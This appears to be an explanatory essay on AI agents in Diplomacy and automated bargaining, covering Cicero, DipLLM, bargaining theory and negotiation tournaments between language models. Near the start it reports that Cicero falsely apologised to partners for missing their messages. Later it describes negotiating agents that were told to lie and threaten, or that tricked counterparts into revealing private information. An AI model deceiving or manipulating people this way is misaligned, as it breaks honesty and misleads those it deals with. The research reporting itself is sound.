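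Cicero persuaded people half as often as other people did, which may reflect poor arguments or a reluctance to trust a machine. The players became fairly good at recognising it, and the accuracy of their guesses about who was a program rose from 0.58 out of 1 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end. People may have been easier to persuade in the 2022 league, where nobody was looking for a program. Programs are harder to identify without conversation. Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* quotes a team member recalling that players had a lot of trouble finding the bot in an earlier test of the simpler game.

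Cicero sometimes misled its partners without breaking a promise, so a count of broken promises leaves these cases out. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, includes the recollections of Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero. When Cicero planned something that a partner would dislike, every honest message about it would have hurt Cicero's position, so the filter removed them all and Cicero said nothing. On the next turn it often apologised, falsely, for not having seen the partner's message in time. It had presumably learned this from human players, who write such apologies after a silence. Partners often forgave Cicero, as long as it didn't use the excuse on them again.

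### How experts responded

Zijlstra also described how Diplodocus played. As Germany, traditionally a land power, it built mostly fleets and attacked Scandinavia, which left its western border open to France. Most people playing France could have attacked but didn't, because they thought a Germany with so many fleets was no threat. As England, it once abandoned its whole homeland, without which it could build no new units. It later recaptured the homeland and finished in a very strong position.

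In another game, Diplodocus played Italy and Zijlstra played Austria. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, which players normally treat as an act of war. It then built fleets and repeatedly gave his units support they didn't need, which he took as an offer of friendship. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately attacked him. The moves worked because he read them as a human player would, whatever calculation produced them.

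These stories fit how the agents choose their moves. Dharna and colleagues suggest that a program trained to maximise its average score accepts risks that experienced people avoid. Zijlstra thinks he and other experts could probably raise their average scores by opening as Diplodocus does, but he dislikes the thought of throwing away a game he might otherwise have done well in.

He did change his play in other ways. When attacked, he now moves towards easily defended areas, such as Scandinavia and Iberia, instead of holding his home centres at all costs. He also looks early for allies who will help him get there. He says this helped him keep up with the program for a long time in one of their tournaments.

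That is evidence that one expert learned from the agents, and he belonged to the team that developed Cicero. The evidence for wider influence is stronger in other games. Dharna and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found that people played Go better after programs surpassed them. They also quote Noam Brown, who helped create the poker program Libratus, as saying that its very large bets have become much more common among professionals.

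New ideas may also lose their value more easily in Diplomacy than in Go. Germany's naval opening works only while France leaves the border alone. If many German players adopted it, French players would have a reason to attack, and the opening could become a mistake. Gray and colleagues had this kind of change in mind when they tested SearchBot against opponents trying to exploit it. A program trained on old human games would not account for the change until someone updated its model of people.

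### A language model that plays without talking

Cicero's language model wrote its messages, and separate networks chose its moves. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to choose the moves, in the version of the game without negotiation.

Xu and colleagues' agent, DipLLM, reads a description of the board and gives orders to one unit at a time, basing each order partly on those it has already given. A player with ten units and 26 possible orders for each has about 1.4 × 10^14 combinations to choose from, but DipLLM makes only ten choices, each among 26 orders. Xu and colleagues prove that choosing in sequence can give each combination the same probability as choosing all the orders at once.

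For training data, they recorded games played by DipNet and used human-regularised planning to estimate how good various orders were. They then trained the language model to favour the orders with high estimates. Human play still influences the training through DipNet, which learned from human games and serves as the imitation policy τ.

Xu and colleagues report that DipLLM outperformed Cicero at this version of the game with 1.5% as much training data. They estimated Cicero's data from the computing hardware its developers used, and they don't count the enormous amount of text the language model had already learned from. Their proof that the method approaches an equilibrium covers only two-player zero-sum games, like the proofs for DORA and Diplodocus. The opponents in their comparisons were other programs, so the result is evidence that a program can reach strong tactics with less Diplomacy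 training data, but it doesn't show how people would respond to DipLLM as an ally.

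## Does greater skill bring a larger share of what is bargained over?

The Diplomacy agents had to find allies and also finish ahead of them, and ordinary bargaining combines the same two tasks. Suppose the owner of a used chair could sell it to a shop for $40, and a buyer could get a similar one elsewhere for $120. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, by a combined $80. Since both gain from a deal, two negotiators who are better at reaching one should both profit. The price only divides the $80, so whatever one side gains from a better price, the other loses.

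Greater skill therefore can't raise everybody's share. At most, a skilled negotiator can take more from a less skilled one, and even that is uncertain, because some advantages in bargaining come from being unable to do something.

### A driver who cannot swerve

Chicken has the same payoffs here as before, but the players are now two drivers heading straight for each other.

| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
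| **Yield** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Dare** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If neither driver can influence the other beforehand, one equilibrium is for each to dare half the time, and each then earns 1.5 on average. If the row player visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the column player gets 1 by yielding and 0 by daring. A column player who reasons perfectly therefore yields, and the row player earns 3 without calculating anything. Throwing away the wheel would have no effect on a column player known never to look at the other car, so that player would be harder to beat.

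A central point of Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* is that a bargainer can gain by giving up options. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to one buyer and no more than $10,000 to anyone else. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, so the seller knows the buyer will refuse it. The seller's best remaining choice is to accept $16,000. This works only if the seller learns of the bet in time, believes it and hasn't made a similar one.

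A driver who sees the other throw away their wheel first should keep their own and yield, so the gain goes to whoever commits first. If both commit at the same moment, they crash and each gets 0, the worst outcome for both, however clever they are.

Suppose a share c of drivers always commit and the rest watch and respond, with two responders averaging 1.5 as before. Committing then earns 3(1 − c) on average, and responding earns 1.5(1 − c) + c. Committing earns more until c reaches 0.6, where both kinds of driver average 1.2. If nobody could commit, they would all average 1.5.

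### Two rules for a fair split

If theory identified one correct split, good reasoners could agree on it and would have no need to commit. John Nash proposed such a rule in 1950. He required it to meet four conditions, or axioms:

- No other deal is better for one player without being worse for the other.
- If the players' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Measuring one player's payoffs in different units doesn't change the deal.
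- Removing deals that the players would not have chosen doesn't change the deal.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. It picks the deal with the largest product of the two players' gains, each measured from what the player would get without a deal.

In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky kept the first three axioms and replaced the last. Under their new axiom, a player must not end up with less when the possible deals improve so that this player could get more whatever the other gets, while the other's best possible result stays the same. Again only one rule fits, and it gives both players the same fraction of the most they could have hoped for.

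The rules can give different splits even in very simple cases. Suppose Alice and Bob may share 12 coins if they agree on a split, but Alice's purse holds only 6. Nash's rule maximizes the product of their shares, so each gets 6. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each the same fraction of the most they could get, which is 6 for Alice and 12 for Bob, so she gets 4 and he gets 8, two thirds of the maximum for each.

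Alice can argue that they would have shared equally if her purse were large, so its small size only rules out splits they wouldn't have chosen. Bob can reply that an equal split gives Alice everything she could carry and him only half of what he could. Each argument is sound given its axioms, and a better mathematician could not refute either. Alice and Bob also each have a selfish reason to prefer their own rule.

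Ariel Rubinstein's model of 1982 does produce a single split, but it needs more information about the negotiation. The players take turns making offers, and each round of delay reduces the value of a deal to a fraction of what it was, δ₁ for the player who offers first and δ₂ for the other. The first player's share is then

(1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

If both fractions are 0.9, the first player gets 53%. If δ₂ is 0.8 instead, the first player gets 71%. Both players in this model reason perfectly, so their shares differ only because of who offers first and how much each player loses by waiting.

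### Agents with different ideas of fairness

Learning agents can also follow incompatible rules of fairness. In this version of the evening-out game, one shared evening has the higher total payoff and the other is more equal:

| | Opera | Football |
|---|---|---|
| **Opera** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Football** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

An agent that wants the highest total payoff considers the opera the cooperative choice, while an agent that wants equal payoffs favours the football. Suppose each also punishes partners that don't cooperate. Either agent does well with a partner that shares its norm. But if the row player wants the highest total and the column player wants equal payoffs, they go to different events, each treats the other as uncooperative, and the punishment keeps both payoffs at 0.

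Stastny and colleagues (2021) argue in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that methods for teaching agents to cooperate generally have this weakness. Researchers had usually tested such methods in games with one cooperative outcome that every agent could accept. When several efficient outcomes competed, agents trained with these methods often failed to cooperate. Stastny and colleagues significantly increased cooperation by training agents that can follow more than one norm, depending on the partner.

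Flexibility did not remove the problem completely, because it can be exploited. If the row player always gives in after a disagreement, a column player who insists on equality gets 2 instead of 1. If neither gives in, both get 0 again. An agent must therefore risk being exploited or failing to agree, and choosing which norm to insist on becomes another game of chicken.

### Preventing the crash without choosing the winner

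In 2021 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a more cautious remedy for people who let agents bargain on their behalf. A safe Pareto improvement, as they called it, changes the game so that nobody ends up worse off than in the original game, however the agents would have played it.

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) uses the choice between letting Alice and Bob play chicken and giving them $5 each to show why choosing between games is hard. Which is better depends on how they would play chicken, and they could play it in several ways. A safe improvement avoids this question because it has to be better however they would play.

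*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes one way to construct such an improvement, called renegotiation. It starts from the agents' ordinary choices. If those lead to a wasteful outcome and both agents support renegotiation, they switch to an outcome that is better for both. In chicken, they could replace a crash with both yielding, which pays 2 each. If each agent would have dared half the time, a crash would have happened in a quarter of games, so the average payoff rises from 1.5 to 2. If one agent would always have dared and the other always yielded, they still get 3 and 1.

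The guarantee depends on the agents' ordinary choices staying the same. If an agent that used to yield starts to dare because crashes have become harmless, its opponent's payoff drops from 3 to 2. The proofs therefore need assumptions about how agents treat a modified game. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), for example, assumes that if two games without strictly dominated actions are identical apart from their labels, the players reach corresponding outcomes in both. The paper studies promises that others can check afterwards.

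Safe improvements make failed bargaining less harmful without settling who gets the larger share. They are easier to accept because neither side has to give up its position. But there may be several less harmful outcomes that could replace a crash. If one favours Alice and another favours Bob, they also have to bargain over which to use.

### A competition between negotiating styles

The largest experiment on automated bargaining so far was a competition modelled on Axelrod's tournaments, with 180,098 negotiations. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results in a preprint, and a version appeared in *PNAS* in 2026. Entrants wrote instructions for a negotiating agent, and every agent ran on the same small language model, GPT-4o-mini. In the preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a table. In the final, 197 agents bargained over the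 price of a chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. The contracts covered several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions.

Vaccaro and colleagues rated how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance, from 0 to 100, and estimated how results changed with each rating. The table shows their estimates scaled to a 50-point difference in rating.

| Exercise | Average result | 50 points more warmth, all talks | 50 points more warmth, deals only | 50 points more dominance, deals only |
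|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | $37 | +$6 | −$6 | No clear effect |
| Chair | $28 | +$3 | No clear effect | +$4 |
| Employment | 1,634 points | +112 points | −33 points | +28 points |
| Rental | 1,900 points | +226 points | −90 points | No clear effect |

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals. In the rental exercise, where 63% of talks ended in a deal, the estimate implies that 50 more points of warmth would raise that to roughly 74%. Each side got 500 points there if the talks failed and an average of about 2,700 if they reached a deal. But when warm agents reached a deal, they usually got a slightly smaller share of it.

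The most ruthless agent, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to lie, threaten and never settle. Its counterparts routinely walked away, according to GlobeNewswire (2026), so it also struggled to claim value for itself. In one negotiation over the chair, it could have sold to the shop for $40 and its buyer could have bought elsewhere for $120. The buyer offered the full $120, but the agent had committed to $140, a price no sensible buyer would pay, and the buyer left.

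An agent could also be both warm and firm. "Therapist 2.0", which rated 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance, sold a chair and a small cushion for $126 to a buyer who could have paid $120 elsewhere. The overall winner, NegoMate, analysed both sides' aims and alternatives before bargaining. It came first in points earned on the contracts, second in the impression it left and third in total value created. Another agent deceived its counterparts into revealing private information. It came second in value claimed but in the bottom 12% for the impression it left.

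These findings are associations, and warmth and dominance together explained no more than about 1% of the variation in what agents earned from individual talks. The warm prompts may also have been better in other ways, since one prompt that rated 0 for warmth told the agent to be as bad at negotiating as possible. All the negotiations were single encounters between copies of one weak model, so the competition compared instructions and provides little evidence about whether a more capable model gets a larger share. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, also cautions that warmth may matter less if one side has such poor alternatives that it will keep negotiating however rudely the other behaves.

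### Stronger and weaker models at the same table

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on skill because its tournament used five different models. Each played as buyer and as seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 items, making 15,000 negotiations. Buyers had a secret maximum price and sellers a secret minimum. A mutually beneficial price existed in 400 of the 600 cases, and in the others the right result was no deal. The seller named a price first, and talks lasted at most ten rounds.

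The table covers the cases where a good deal was possible. A model's share is the part of the gap between the two secret limits that it wins. The adjusted share counts failed talks as 0.

| Model | Share as buyer | Adjusted share as buyer | Share as seller | Adjusted share as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 46.3% | 77.0% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 43.4% | 72.6% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 33.1% | 49.6% | 45.7% |
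| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 32.1% | 57.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 21.0% | 57.6% | 54.7% |

Averaged over both roles, o3 took 62% of the gains in completed deals and Gemini 2.5 Flash took 41%. o3 also had the highest deal rate, at 98.0% as a buyer and 95.6% as a seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum, compared with about twice for the others, and then conceded fastest. As a buyer, it conceded more slowly than any other model. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer but ended with the smallest share and the lowest deal rate.

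o3 started high and then made concessions, which may explain why its result seems to contradict the competition's. The ruthless agent in the competition, "The Art of the Deal", also started high but stayed there, and its demands ruined its talks. A high first offer leaves room to find out what a particular buyer will pay.

Much of o3's advantage depended on whom it faced. As a seller, it took 88.4% of the gains against Gemini 2.5 Flash but 67.7% against a copy of itself. The copy, as buyer, got the other 32.3% despite being equally capable, so that difference came from the roles. When no good deal existed, GPT-4.1 sold below its own minimum in 11.5% of talks with o3 as the buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%, and a copy of o3 never did. Some of what a strong negotiator wins is therefore money that a better opponent would not have given away.

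Training also improved one ability at the expense of the other. Bergemann and colleagues first trained smaller models to imitate examples of negotiation, which roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but led them to reach fewer deals. Further training by trial and error against GPT-4.1 restored the number of deals but reversed part of the increase in share. The researchers attribute this reversal to the reward, which did not distinguish well enough between a sensible refusal and a bad agreement.

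All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and their instructions already included expert advice such as opening with an aggressive offer. Some models bargained much better than others under these tournament rules, but none faced people or opponents programmed to hold firm.

### The case that skill still pays

Negotiators can be good or bad at predicting, persuading and committing, so a stronger agent could gain on average even if commitment sometimes beats calculation. Suppose the chair's seller, who can get $40 from the shop, makes a single final offer. Half of all buyers would pay up to $80 and half up to $120. Asking $80 always gains the seller $40 over the shop's price. Asking $120 gains $80 half the time, which is also $40 on average. A seller who can tell the two kinds of buyer apart asks each for their limit and gains $60 on average. Compared with always asking $80, no sales are lost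 and the extra $20 comes from the buyers.

Prediction also helps in chicken. In the earlier pool, 60% of drivers committed, the rest responded, and everyone averaged 1.2. A driver who could recognise the committed ones in advance would average 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 by yielding to them and committing against the others.

Other experiments give this view some support. *The art of the automated negotiation*, from Stanford HAI, reports that buyers with weaker agents tended to pay around 2% more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's. If a $100 item left $10 to bargain over, that difference would be a fifth of the gains. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared how 216 people, several language models and programs that used Bayesian calculations played the same trading games. The Bayesian programs extracted the most surplus, even though other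 players often rejected their aggressive proposals.

However, skill with words does not always make a good bargainer. Cicero persuaded people only half as often as other people did. *LLM Rationalis* found that four language models opened at extreme prices and held to fixed targets whatever their bargaining position, while people adjusted to the situation.

The argument is weakest on commitment, which takes little ability. A program of a few lines can refuse every price below $100. Choosing the right demand, making it believable and announcing it first do take skill, but the simple program still gets its price from any counterpart that would rather pay than lose the deal. In chicken, a perceptive driver earns 1 against a committed driver, who earns 3. If perceptive drivers became common, committed drivers would earn even more on average. The learners that others could extort in the prisoner's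 dilemma had the same weakness. The argument for skill is therefore convincing when the pool has many weak or predictable players, but much less so when its players are stubborn.

### Naive, stubborn and equally able counterparts

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by pairing the same strong and weak agents with three kinds of counterpart. Every agent would bargain over the same items in both roles, and the experimenters would record the deal rate and the share of the gains separately.

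The naive counterpart would concede quickly, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when buying. Nearly everyone expects the stronger agent to take more against such a counterpart, so this part mainly measures how large the advantage can get.

The stubborn counterpart would announce a price at the start and never change it. Since the experimenters know both sides' limits, they could set the price to leave the agent 30% of the gains. In a single negotiation, the agent's best response is to accept. If strong and weak agents both get 30% whenever they agree, skill brings no larger share against a commitment, although a strong agent may still earn more by losing fewer deals. In a second version, the counterpart would give way if the agent committed first. If stronger agents committed first more often, that would show that commitment can be a skill.

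As an equally able counterpart, a model from another developer would be better than a copy of the agent, because two copies that swap roles must each average half of the gains and may also share the same idea of fairness. The deal rate is then the important result. If strong pairs agree more often than weak pairs, skill increases the total gains to be divided. If they agree less often, strong pairs are losing gains to competing commitments or norms.

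The 15,000 negotiations cover naive and equally able counterparts to some extent, but not stubborn ones. The experimenters should also let the same pairs meet repeatedly. An agent that rejects an offer of 30% loses money that day, but it might get a better offer next time if its counterpart learns.
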